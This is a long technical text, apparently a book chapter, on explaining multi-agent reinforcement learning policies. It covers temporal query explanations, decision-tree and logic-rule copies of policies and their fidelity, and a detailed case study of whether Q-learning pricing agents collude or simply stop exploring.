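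The user picks a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the drone has detected the victim. A program then runs the trained policy and counts how often each combination of facts leads to another. With six facts per robot, the resulting graph had 63 states and 577 transitions, too many to read, so the summary charts only the most probable path, showing which robots completed each task and in what order. On that path, the drone and a ground robot rescue the victim, the ground robots remove the obstacle, and the drone puts out the fire.

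The most probable path isn't always typical. Suppose a team starts with the victim in 60% of episodes and then continues in one of two equally likely ways. In the other 40%, it starts with the obstacle and continues in the same way 90% of the time. The most probable path starts with the obstacle, because 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 is more than 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, even though the team usually starts with the victim. If a path is long, the team is also unlikely to follow all of it, even if it is the most probable one. With four robots, the most probable path had 23 states. If each of its 22 transitions had a probability of 0.9, the team would follow the whole path in only about 10% of episodes.

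Users can also ask questions such as "When does the drone rescue the victim?" The program sorts the graph's states into those in which the drone does this and those in which it doesn't. The Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard way of simplifying logical formulas, then finds a minimal formula that is true of the first group and false of the second. It merges cases, so if the drone rescues the victim whether or not it has detected the fire, the formula leaves out the fire. A template then turns the formula into a sentence.

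To answer a "why not" question, the program compares the state the user asks about with states in which the agents do act as the user expected. To answer a "what" question, it reports the relevant action the agents take most often under the given conditions.

On its own, this procedure produced answers cluttered with irrelevant facts, such as whether a ground robot had detected the fire, and in larger cases it ran for over an hour without finishing. Boggess and colleagues therefore specified which agents and facts matter for each task, and the procedure then produced answers within seconds for up to 19 robots. But some of the content now comes from the researchers. An answer that includes the drone's need for a ground robot's help, for example, repeats a task rule they supplied.

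In a study with 116 participants, people who saw the chart answered an average of 1.8 out of 2 questions correctly, compared with 0.9 for those who saw an animation of the same path. People who saw the filtered answers to queries got 5.2 out of 6 right, compared with 2.3 for the unfiltered answers. The sample questions ask what the robots would do "based on the explanation", so a high score shows that people understood the explanation but doesn't show whether it was true of the policy.

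### Asking about a different order

A user may have a whole alternative plan in mind, such as removing the obstacle before fighting the fire. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023), in *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*, translate such a plan into a formula of temporal logic, which describes the order of events:

P>0 [ eventually (obstacle removed, and eventually (fire out)) ]

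The formula is true if at least one path through the graph with a probability above zero contains the two events in this order. A model checker, a program that searches such graphs exhaustively, looks for such a path. If it finds one, the plan is possible under the policy.

If the plan doesn't occur in the recorded episodes, they may just not include the behaviour. The program runs the policy again from rarely sampled situations that already match part of the plan. If the plan still doesn't occur, the program explains the first failure, corrects the plan at that point and checks the rest. One explanation was that the plan fails at the obstacle because the fire "must" be dealt with first.

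The word "must" is stronger than the evidence. In the experiments, the program added ten runs of up to 50 steps. If a behaviour occurs in 5% of such runs, all ten will miss it about 60% of the time. Boggess and colleagues acknowledge that the conclusion holds only with high probability, given enough runs. The explanation also doesn't distinguish a rule of the environment from a pattern in the learned policy. The fire may block the way to the obstacle, or the robots may be able to start with the obstacle but never have learned to.

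The 88 participants in this study answered an average of 3.1 out of 4 questions correctly with these explanations and 0.6 with explanations from an adapted single-agent method. That method explained only the first failure in a plan, and answering the question in the published example required knowing the second.

### Agents without a shared clock

Independent Q-learners have no joint policy. Each acts on its own observations and may not know what the others have done. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) extend the approach to such teams in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, assuming that the agents' logs have no common clock.

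Suppose robot 1 puts out a fire and then helps to rescue a victim. Robot 2 removes an obstacle and then helps with the same rescue, while robot 3 only checks the stairs. The method works as follows:

1. Extract the sequence of completed tasks from each robot's log, using its rewards and changes of state. For robot 1, this is fire, then victim.
2. Combine the sequences into one diagram, with a node for each task and an arrow from each task to the next one the same robot completed. Here, arrows lead from the fire and the obstacle to the victim. Delete any arrow that a longer route makes redundant.
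3. To find out when robots 1 and 2 rescue the victim, look for tasks connected to the rescue by a path of arrows. The fire and the obstacle certainly came first. The stairs have no such path, so they go on a list of uncertain conditions.
4. Do this for many episodes, code each node as a row of yes-or-no facts, and use Quine–McCluskey to find a minimal formula that separates the rescues from everything else. A template marks certain conditions with "must" and uncertain ones with "may".

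The explanation would be roughly: "For robots 1 and 2 to rescue the victim, the fire must be out and the obstacle must be removed. The stairs may need to be checked."

The diagram in the second step is a Hasse diagram, which shows a partial order, where only some pairs of tasks have a known order. The fire and the obstacle both come before the rescue, but the logs don't show which of the two comes first.

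In a search-and-rescue task with nine agents and seven tasks, each diagram had 8 nodes, compared with 534 for a baseline that draws a separate graph for each agent. A diagram has one node for each task and one for the start, so seven completed tasks give eight nodes whatever the robots do. But each diagram covers only one episode, while the baseline's 534 nodes cover 100. All 100 diagrams were different, so showing every episode would take about 800 nodes. Boggess and colleagues suggest presenting the most frequent diagram, but here each one occurred only once.

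People still found the diagrams' content easier to use. In a study with 20 participants, they answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly using tables of who did what and lists of ordering rules derived from the diagrams, compared with 3.1 using the baseline. The baseline showed each agent's most likely sequence separately, and those sequences may not combine into anything the team actually does. Participants rated the new summaries significantly higher on only one of seven qualities, completeness.

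The explanations did better in a second study, where 21 people answered significantly more "when", "why not" and "what" questions correctly with them than with the baseline, and rated them higher on all seven qualities. The comparison somewhat favoured the new method, because the baseline never listed uncertain tasks and at least one question asked participants to select every task that could come next.

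In the largest warehouse test, with four agents and 19 tasks, the answer to a "when" question contained no certain conditions and 153 uncertain ones. The robots worked so independently that the logs rarely showed which task came first. An answer with 153 uncertain conditions is unusable, but it is less misleading than the baseline's, which presented 267 conditions as certain. Timestamps from a shared clock would put the tasks of each episode in order, but they wouldn't show whether one task depended on another.

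All the agents in these three papers used actor-critic methods, but the procedure needs only recorded episodes, so it should work for Q-learners too. Wai, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Sequences of Actions in Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, have already summarised StarCraft battles fought by QMIX agents with a different method. They stored the agents' actions in a memory network that groups similar events, and condensed one battle of 254 time steps into 26 entries, such as moving north from step 37 to step 48. More than 80% of viewers' ratings were favourable, but the study did not test whether the summaries helped viewers predict or explain anything.

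### What a summary leaves out

A summary describes regularities in behavior, and different causes can produce the same regularity. In an earlier example, a potential-based shaping reward drew two hunters to the less valuable prey on the right. Two hunters trained without shaping could have settled there by chance. "The hunters go right together" accurately describes both pairs, and observing more episodes would not show which pair was trained with shaping.

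The same problem affects the conditions in a "when" explanation. If robot 1 always puts out the fire before the rescue, the fire being out becomes a condition of the rescue. The robot may be responding to that condition, or it may just pass the fire on its way to the victim. A researcher could test this by starting an episode with the fire burning and robot 1 beside the victim.

### Copying the policy into a decision tree

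A decision tree chooses an action through a series of simple tests, such as "Is the prey less than three cells away?" Each answer leads to another test or to an action. A tree of depth 6 applies at most six tests to any situation and has at most 64 endpoints, so a person can read all of it.

Most work on copying policies into trees builds on VIPER, which Bastani and colleagues published in 2018. VIPER trains a tree to imitate the trained network. In each round, it runs the latest tree, records the action the network would have chosen in each situation the tree reached, and adds these examples to the training data. It does this because a small mistake by the tree could lead to situations the network never reached, and a tree fitted only to the network's own runs would have no examples of them. After several rounds, VIPER keeps the tree that performs best.

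A small tree can't copy everything, so VIPER samples some situations more often than others. For a greedy Q-learner, the weight is:

weight(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

A situation with Q-values of 4.10, 4.05 and 1.20 has a weight of 2.90. If the lowest value were 4.00, the weight would be 0.10, and the situation would appear in the training data only 1/29 as often. Correct potential-based shaping doesn't affect these weights because it lowers all Q-values in a state by the same amount.

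In *MAVIPER*, Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022) adapted the method to teams in two ways. The first, IVIPER, trains each agent's tree while its teammates keep their networks, but a tree that works well beside expert teammates may fail beside other trees. The second, MAVIPER, therefore has all the trees play together and grows them in turn, one level at a time. It predicts what the other agents' finished trees will do and discards training examples in which too few of them would choose correctly, because one agent's correct move may achieve little if its teammates make mistakes.

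The experts were again actor-critic agents, though the method also works with Q-learners. Milani and colleagues tested trees of up to depth 6 on three small tasks. When one agent used a MAVIPER tree and the others kept their networks, the team kept more than 75% of its original performance on every task. Coordination was harder. In one task, two defenders have to cover two targets so that an opponent can't tell which is real. At depth 4, teams of MAVIPER trees succeeded about 77% of the time against a range of opponents, compared with 33% for IVIPER trees.

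The trees also suggest why, since each MAVIPER defender mostly tested the position of a different target, whereas both IVIPER defenders concentrated on the real one. This explains how the trees divide the work, but the expert networks may divide it differently, because MAVIPER trains its trees to fit each other as well as to imitate the networks.

Milani and colleagues measured performance rather than similarity to the expert because they meant the trees to replace the networks. The tree is then the policy, so reading it gives a faithful explanation of what the agent does. Chen, Milani and colleagues (2025) have the same aim in *Making Teams and Influencing Agents*. Their HYDRAVIPER algorithm chooses training examples by their importance to the whole team but trains each tree separately, and it matches earlier methods' performance in much less time. Anyone who can accept some loss of performance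 can replace the network and avoid the question of whether a copy is faithful.

### How closely does the copy agree?

If the network stays in use, the copy is useful as an explanation only if it makes the same choices. The usual measure, often called fidelity, is:

fidelity = situations in which both choose the same action / all situations tested

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) reports a fidelity of 97.9% for teams of five to seven drones that send each other messages, meaning that the decision trees matched the drones' networks on 97.9% of 20,000 examples not used to train the trees. At that rate, a tree would differ from its drone's network about twice in 100 steps. If the errors were independent, at least one of five trees would differ from its network in about 10% of steps.

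This accuracy made the trees less readable. Each tree had about 1,800 tests. A person can follow the 15 or fewer that lead to one action, but can't take in the whole policy. The trees also used features that the researchers had designed, such as the distance to the nearest target. Fidelity was only 78.2% when the trees used the drones' raw observations instead.

Large trees can still be useful for automated checking. Farooq and Iqbal ran a model checker on theirs, which confirmed 16 of 18 desired properties and put the risk of a collision at 0.3%. This formal analysis covered only the trees, so they also needed to run the original networks. The results differed by less than 0.6 percentage points.

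High fidelity and good performance don't always go together. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) compares simple copies of single agents on Atari games. One copy in Ms. Pac-Man matched the original's actions 82.9% of the time but played badly. In Road Runner, a tree copied from a deep Q-network matched only 54.7% of the network's actions but played better than the network. A few wrong moves can ruin a game, and many different moves can be equally good. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) notes that a small tree trained to imitate a complex policy may waste its limited capacity and perform poorly.

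A fidelity score also needs a baseline. If an agent goes forward 90% of the time, a copy that always goes forward scores 90% and explains nothing. *ReShap* (2026) had to leave out one type of copy in two Atari games because the recorded agent had used only one action. Even a perfect score may not mean much for a network that is still changing. At the rate of policy churn measured for Double DQN on Atari, a network would choose the same action as it would have one update earlier only about 91% of the time.

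### Logic rules

Rules can be easier to read than trees because each one can be read on its own. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) derives them from recorded behaviour. For each step, a learning program called ILASP receives the situation, the action the agent took and the actions it didn't take. ILASP then looks for the shortest set of rules that reproduces these choices. In a simulated warehouse, one such rule is to turn right when the agent is carrying a requested shelf and a delivery point is to the east.

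The "activation rate" measures how often the rules produce a given action when the agent takes it. In the warehouse, where two agents had learned with a policy-gradient method, the rate for the full set of rules rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end. The rules therefore failed to reproduce most of what the agents did, even though they look sensible. They reproduced shelf loading much better than movement, perhaps because a robot can reach the same place by many routes.

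The activation rate also doesn't count the times a rule predicts an action the agent didn't take. Suppose an agent goes forward 60 times and left 40 times. A rule to go forward in every situation would have an activation rate of 100% for going forward, although it would be wrong all 40 times the agent went left. ILASP's training examples discourage such rules.

Agreement can also fall when the environment changes. When Veronese and colleagues tested the warehouse rules on agents in other versions of the warehouse, the activation rate generally dropped, especially on larger grids. The loading rules were affected least.

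### When the copy and the original agree

Before using a copy to explain a particular decision, a researcher should check that the copy and the original policy choose the same action in that situation. If they don't, the copy explains a decision that the agent never made. The check is most likely to matter after an accident, because accidents often happen in unusual situations that the training data hardly covered.

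A simpler policy may choose the same actions as the learned one for different reasons. Suppose that in every recorded episode a hunter's partner was on the same side as the prey. A decision tree that follows the partner would then choose the same actions in those episodes as a network that follows the prey. Moving only the partner would reveal the difference, because it would change the tree's choice but not the network's.

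Any explanation built on the copy inherits such errors. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) copies a policy into a decision tree, then has a language model write the explanation using information from the tree. The text can be fluent and match the tree exactly, yet give a reason the agent never used.

### Is prediction enough?

People who can predict an agent better don't necessarily know why it acts as it does. The onlooker in the first section thought that a hunter was holding its side while its partner came round. With that belief, the onlooker could predict the hunter's moves quite well, even though the hunter couldn't see its partner. User studies that count correct predictions can't distinguish a true explanation from a false one that happens to fit the agent's behavior.

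One reply is that an operator may only need to predict what the agents will do. Boggess and colleagues describe a person who works alongside rescue robots in the field and has to decide which tasks are urgent and where to send help. That person needs to know whether the robots will reach the victim without assistance, and gains little from learning which training partner accounts for the size of a Q-value. For this purpose, a summary that is right 95% of the time is better than a faithful but unusable account of the network.

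The reply is convincing as long as the robots, their teammates and their surroundings stay roughly as they were in the recordings. Suppose an operator knows only that two hunters catch the prey in 90% of episodes. If someone replaces one hunter with another that rarely joins in, the remaining hunter will keep approaching the prey, but most hunts will fail. The operator could not have predicted this from the old episodes, but could have expected it if they had known that the remaining hunter's high Q-value depended on its partner.

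## Does a fully readable Q-table explain behaviour? The case of pricing agents

Economists have studied pairs of Q-learning agents that set prices for competing firms. This case has none of the neural networks, limited views or shaped rewards that complicated most of the earlier examples. Each agent observes both firms' last prices, its reward is its firm's profit, and its whole policy fits in a table that anyone can read. Even so, researchers have argued since 2020 about why these agents keep their prices high.

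### Two agents and a price grid

The standard version comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. In each period, each agent chooses one of 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97. Most customers prefer the cheaper firm, but some choose the more expensive one and some buy nothing.

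The competitive price, about 1.47, is the Nash equilibrium of a single period. The monopoly price, about 1.93, gives the two firms the highest joint profit. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, calculated what a firm earns per period at these two prices:

| | Rival charges 1.93 | Rival charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm charges 1.93 | 0.338 | 0.118 |
| Firm charges 1.47 | 0.368 | 0.223 |

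Both firms earn more at the monopoly price than at the competitive price, but either could earn still more for a while by undercutting the other.

An agent's state is the pair of prices from the previous period. There are 15 × 15 = 225 such pairs, so each agent has a table of 225 × 15 = 3,375 Q-values. The agents use ε-greedy selection, with ε falling gradually from 1 towards 0, and a discount factor of 0.95. They are not guaranteed to settle, because of non-stationarity, but nearly all of them did. Calvano and colleagues counted training as finished once neither agent's greedy price had changed in any state for 100,000 periods, which typically took between 400,000 and several million periods.

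They measured the agents' success by the profit gain, which is 0% at competitive profits and 100% at monopoly profits. The gain averaged between 70% and 90% across a wide range of learning and exploration rates, and 85% in the 1,000 sessions they examined most closely. The agents could communicate only through their prices, and nobody had told them to cooperate.

### The forced price cut

Economists count high prices as collusion only if a scheme of rewards and punishments makes undercutting unprofitable. Without such a scheme, the agents may simply have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable.

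Calvano and colleagues could look up what each agent would do in all 225 states, but found the policies hard to describe. The policies varied greatly from session to session. Even averaging the tables of agents that had settled on the same prices produced no recognisable pattern, apart from a high price in the state where they had settled and lower prices elsewhere.

The researchers therefore forced one of the trained agents to cut its price for a single period, then let both agents follow their tables. The rival responded by cutting its own price. When the old price was 1.78, for example, the rival's next price averaged about 1.54, regardless of the size of the forced cut. In most cases, both agents returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the discounted profit of the agent that made it in more than 95% of cases.

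Calvano and colleagues concluded that the rival was punishing the price cut, because after a small cut both agents set even lower prices in the next period, which would be odd if they were just returning to a stable price. Agents also priced much more competitively when punishment was impossible or pointless. Those without memory earned only modest profit gains, and lowering the discount factor to 0.35 reduced the gain to 16%.

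### Objections

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, reported that price rises set off price wars too. They also found that agents could settle on outcomes worse than the competitive one and respond in the same way to departures from them. A firm protecting a cartel would have no obvious reason to do either.

Den Boer and colleagues showed that the response to a forced cut can look like punishment even when the policies give one agent every reason to undercut. Their example uses only two prices, high and low, and two agents, here called A and B:

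| Last prices (A, B) | A's next price | B's next price |
|---|---|---|
| High, high | High | High |
| Low, high | Low | Low |
| High, low | High | High |
| Low, low | High | High |

Suppose both agents charge the high price and an experimenter forces A to cut. Both then charge the low price once and return to the high one. Using the profits above, A earns 0.368 and then 0.223, instead of 0.338 twice, so the cut doesn't pay. But if B cuts its price, A keeps charging the high price, so B could undercut and earn 0.368 in every period. Forcing B to cut would have exposed this, so a convincing test has to cover both agents and more than one kind of deviation.

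When den Boer and colleagues trained agents with these two prices, both firms ended up charging high prices about 75% of the time. Yet only about 43% of runs reached an equilibrium in which the policies rewarded high prices and punished low ones, so something else must have caused much of the high pricing.

Banchio and Mantegazza proposed one in 2022. They studied agents with no memory, which therefore cannot punish each other, in a prisoner's dilemma, a game whose payoffs are ordered like the profits in the first table. These agents should learn to undercut, but some kept alternating between cooperating and undercutting. Each agent updates only the Q-value of the action it has just taken, and the value of undercutting is updated faster than that of cooperating. The two values can then stay almost equal as they change, so that the greedy action keeps switching. The agents' estimation errors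 are also correlated, because both learn from the same joint actions. The effect disappeared when the agents explored more or started from neutral Q-values.

Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn also tested how much the agents' behaviour depended on their training partners. In a version with 20 prices, they paired agents from separate training sessions and switched learning off. On average, the new pairs priced competitively, which the researchers attributed to overfitting to the training partner. However, when each agent's state contained only its own last price, prices stayed high after the change of partner.

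Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, found that agents can learn reward-punishment schemes that ignore the rival's actions. In these schemes, an agent punishes itself after cutting its price. Checking whether an agent takes its rival's prices as input therefore does not reliably detect collusion.

### The case for genuine collusion

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) accepted in *Algorithmic collusion* that some high prices are "spurious", meaning that the agents miss a chance to earn more. They argued that spurious high prices arise mainly when agents explore in the wrong way.

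They compared two methods in a market where the product costs 1 to make and customers will pay up to 2. Some agents started with very high Q-values for every price. Each price they tried earned less than its Q-value, so they moved on to the next. These agents ended up with high prices even if they had no memory or gave future profits little weight. Other agents started from neutral values and explored at random, as in 2020. Those without memory almost always settled on the lowest available price above cost, about 1.07. Those with memory and a high enough discount factor earned more than 80% of monopoly profits and responded to forced price cuts as before.

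The researchers also replied to Epivent and Lambin, whose paper had been circulating since 2022. They argued that agents that punish price rises as well as cuts could still be genuinely colluding, because a textbook strategy called grim trigger does the same. It cooperates until someone deviates and then charges the competitive price for ever. However, they found it puzzling that agents would learn such a strategy by trial and error.

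The comparison is good evidence that, with random exploration, agents need memory and patience to learn high prices. But it doesn't show that a trained pair keeps prices high because of how the agents respond to price cuts. Showing that requires checking whether an agent could gain from a longer or cleverer deviation.

### An audit of 1,024 pairs

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) ran this check and several others in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They trained 1,024 pairs of agents in the 2020 market for two million periods each, then froze the tables, so the agents stopped learning and always took the greedy action.

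Their collusion index is based on prices, with 0 for the competitive price and 1 for the monopoly price. The pairs averaged 0.67, which corresponds to a price of about 1.775. If both firms charge that price, the profit gain is about 87%, close to the 85% from 2020. The forced price cut also had the same effect as before. The rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and 1,006 pairs returned to their earlier prices or price cycle.

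Next, they forced one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs the rival cut its price, on average from 1.78 to about 1.51, and then both agents returned to their earlier prices. This confirms Epivent and Lambin's finding. The rival does not respond only to undercutting, though a rule that responds to every price change could still deter undercutting.

To find out why the prices return, the researchers followed each pair's tables from every starting point. With learning and exploration switched off, the agents' last two prices determine their next two, so each of the 225 possible price combinations leads to exactly one next combination. The prices must eventually enter a loop, called an attractor, which can be a single combination. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, every combination led to the same attractor. Such a pair will return to its usual prices after any disturbance,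 because it can't end up anywhere else. Calvano and colleagues had found much the same in 92% of their sessions, but described it as agents learning to restart cooperation.

As a control, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled 1,024 pairs of Q-tables with random values. Agents using these tables returned to their earlier prices in 70% of trials and took about 14 periods, compared with 99% and 5 periods for trained agents. A return to the earlier price is therefore weak evidence of a learned strategy, because most untrained pairs also return.

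A single attractor doesn't rule out punishment either. Suppose two agents in the two-price market both play win-stay, lose-shift, charging the high price if they charged the same price last time and the low price otherwise. After one agent undercuts, both charge the low price once and then return to the high one. Every state leads back to high prices, so there is only one attractor, but neither agent can gain by deviating at a discount factor of 0.95. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) found that the most successful algorithms in a simplified market learned this strategy.

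Noise alone does not explain the low prices that follow a disturbance, because prices picked at random from the grid would average 1.70, well above the rivals' typical response of about 1.5. Training did surround the usual prices with low ones, so the remaining question is whether this is enough to make undercutting a bad idea.

A one-period price cut was unprofitable in 946 of the 1,024 pairs, or 92%. On average, it brought an immediate gain of 0.035 and later losses of 0.208. But this test assumes that the agent goes straight back to its own table after the cut. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore also calculated the best possible policy against each frozen partner, which a computer can do exactly because there are only 225 states. The best policy increased discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Both agents were already doing as well as they could in only one pair.

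An agent that knew its partner's table would therefore not be deterred. The researchers conclude that high prices last because the agents stop exploring before they find anything better.

This is hard to reconcile with the 2020 finding that about half of the sessions had reached a Nash equilibrium, at least in the states the agents actually visited. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe the earlier calculation considered only one price change at a time, whereas a profitable plan may need several. However, Calvano and colleagues write that they compared each agent's policy with the best response to its rival's. Differences in training may also explain some of the discrepancy. In the audit, training stopped after a fixed number of periods, and play restarted from random prices every 10,000 periods. In five pairs trained without restarts until their policies were stable, the average gain from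 the best policy was smaller, at 10.4%. Repeating the calculation on a thousand such pairs would help resolve the discrepancy.

The researchers also wrote punishment rules by hand into tables of the same size, and these rules worked as intended against a scripted rival. A lack of space in the table therefore can't explain why the agents didn't learn such rules. In another test, the researchers paired the trained agents with a scripted grim-trigger opponent that started at the high price. Within four periods, 77% of the agents had undercut it and set off permanent low prices. The agents could no longer learn and had no way of knowing what the opponent would do, so this result should count less heavily against them.

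In the re-matching test, which gave the clearest result, the collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134 when agents from different pairs played each other. It fell just as far when both agents came from pairs that had settled on the same price, so having learned the same price was not enough to sustain collusion. Calvano and colleagues had run this test in 2020 with learning switched on. The profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then largely recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time.

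The audit covers one market, one discount factor and agents with tables. Its results for finer price grids also need careful interpretation. With 200 prices instead of 15, the index fell to 0.23. The researchers see this as support for their account, because the same amount of exploration has to cover many more states. But according to den Boer and colleagues, an agent facing a rival that prices at random should charge about 1.58, which is an index of 0.24. The agents on the finest grids may therefore have learned little more than how to respond to the random prices of early training.

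Researchers still disagree about whether pricing agents learn reward-punishment strategies. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that the learned tables amount to grim trigger under certain conditions. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) still interprets a price cut followed by a return to the earlier price as a reward-punishment scheme.

### Agents that keep exploring

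The audited agents could remain at high prices because they had stopped exploring. A firm in a changing market might want its agent to keep exploring. In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) studied agents with constant learning and exploration rates in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Such agents never settle on one pair of policies, so the researchers measured the fraction of time the agents cooperated.

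They compared two equilibria, one in which both agents use win-stay, lose-shift and one in which both always undercut. The agents leave an equilibrium when random fluctuations reverse the order of two Q-values in some state. This is most likely where the action gap is smallest, so the equilibrium whose smallest gap is larger should last longer.

If we ignore the effect of exploration on the Q-values in the two-price market, an agent that undercuts once under win-stay, lose-shift gains 0.030 now and loses 0.115 in the next period. At a discount factor of 0.95, the high price is therefore better by about 0.08. If both agents always charge the low price, an agent that switches to the high price once loses 0.105. This is larger than the 0.08 gap, so low prices should dominate. This fits den Boer and colleagues' finding that agents in this market colluded much less when exploration stayed at 10%.

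Other payoffs favour cooperation. Suppose undercutting a cooperator earns 1, mutual cooperation 0.8, mutual undercutting 0.1 and cooperating alone 0. At a discount factor of 0.85, the gaps are then about 0.10 for constant undercutting and 0.40 for win-stay, lose-shift.

Meylahn and Schäfer tested the full version of this rule on 13,680 combinations of settings, with ten runs of 200 million periods for each. They scored its predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and always giving the same answer earns at most 0.5. The rule scored about 0.91 at predicting whether cooperative policies would be in place most of the time. It scored only 0.6 to 0.7 at predicting whether both agents would cooperate in most periods, partly because the agents often took turns undercutting each other. The rule is therefore better at predicting when constant undercutting breaks down than when full cooperation takes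 over.

Gaps between Q-values help explain the pricing agents' behaviour over millions of periods, rather than at a single decision. The researchers derived these gaps from the payoffs and both agents' policies, not from one agent's table. They don't call the result collusion, because that would also require showing that firms have reason to use such agents.

### Why the mechanism matters to competition law

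Customers pay the same high price whether or not a threat keeps it there, but its legality depends on how it came about. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski et al., 2025) explains that an agreement between competitors to limit competition is illegal in many countries, but keeping prices high by reacting to each other without an agreement generally isn't. One reason is that courts would struggle to devise a workable remedy.

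Calvano and colleagues argued in 2020 that authorities tolerate such tacit collusion partly because they think people rarely manage it, but that pricing algorithms might. They also saw an advantage for regulators, who could demand a firm's software and test it in a simulated market. The re-matching results show that such a test could mislead, because an agent that keeps prices high with its usual rival may look almost competitive when it faces an unfamiliar one. Investigators would therefore need both firms' agents as they were at the time of the suspected collusion.

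The choice of remedy also depends on the mechanism. Carissimo and colleagues note that some legal scholars have proposed banning algorithms that respond to competitors' past prices. Such a ban makes sense if retaliation keeps prices high, but in Eschenbaum and colleagues' experiment, high prices were more robust when agents saw only their own last price. If high prices depend on a convention between two particular agents, replacing or retraining one of them would disrupt it, at least until they learned a new one. Lambin argues that mistaking apparent punishment for genuine collusion has already led to misguided policy recommendations.

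Carissimo and colleagues would look at the designers instead. They simulated a simpler market in which two designers each chose a learning rate, exploration rate and discount factor. When each designer's choice was the best response to the other's, prices ended up only slightly above the competitive level. Highly collusive prices required settings that the designers would not have chosen independently. On this view, the evidence of collusion would be in how the firms set up their agents, and neither Q-table records those settings.

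It is also uncertain how much these experiments reveal about real markets. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) cites a survey in which 27% of companies offering repricing software said their algorithms were self-learning, but calls Q-learning too slow to train in a live market. The agents need hundreds of thousands of periods to settle, while Den Boer and colleagues calculated that, at a discount factor of 0.95, everything after the first 165 periods contributes less than 0.1% of a firm's discounted profit.

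### Tests for an explanation

Researchers could read every Q-value, and separate groups reproduced the response to a forced price cut, but they still disagreed about what it meant because it fitted several explanations. The experiments that helped to tell these apart would also be useful for other multi-agent Q-learners:

- Change the supposed trigger. If an agent is punishing undercutting, a harmless disturbance should not produce the same response, unless the explanation says why it would.
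- Repeat the test on random policies. Whatever they also do is not evidence of learning.
- Repeat it on hand-built policies that are known to contain the supposed mechanism. If the test misses punishment there, its failure to find punishment in trained agents means little. The audit used its hand-built tables only to show that punishment rules would fit.
- Pair the agent with a partner from another training run and keep learning switched off. If the behaviour disappears, the explanation has to include the original partner.
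- Calculate the best response to the frozen partner. An explanation that says an agent has no reason to deviate is false if a better policy exists.
- Train new agents without the supposed cause, such as memory of past prices, and see whether the behaviour still develops.

Only the last test requires training new agents of the same kind. This takes a few seconds per session for agents with small tables, but far longer for a team of deep Q-networks. Calculating an exact best response is also practical only when there are few states. For larger systems, researchers can instead train a new agent against the frozen partner. If the new agent earns more than the original, it has found a profitable deviation, but if it doesn't, a better policy may still exist.
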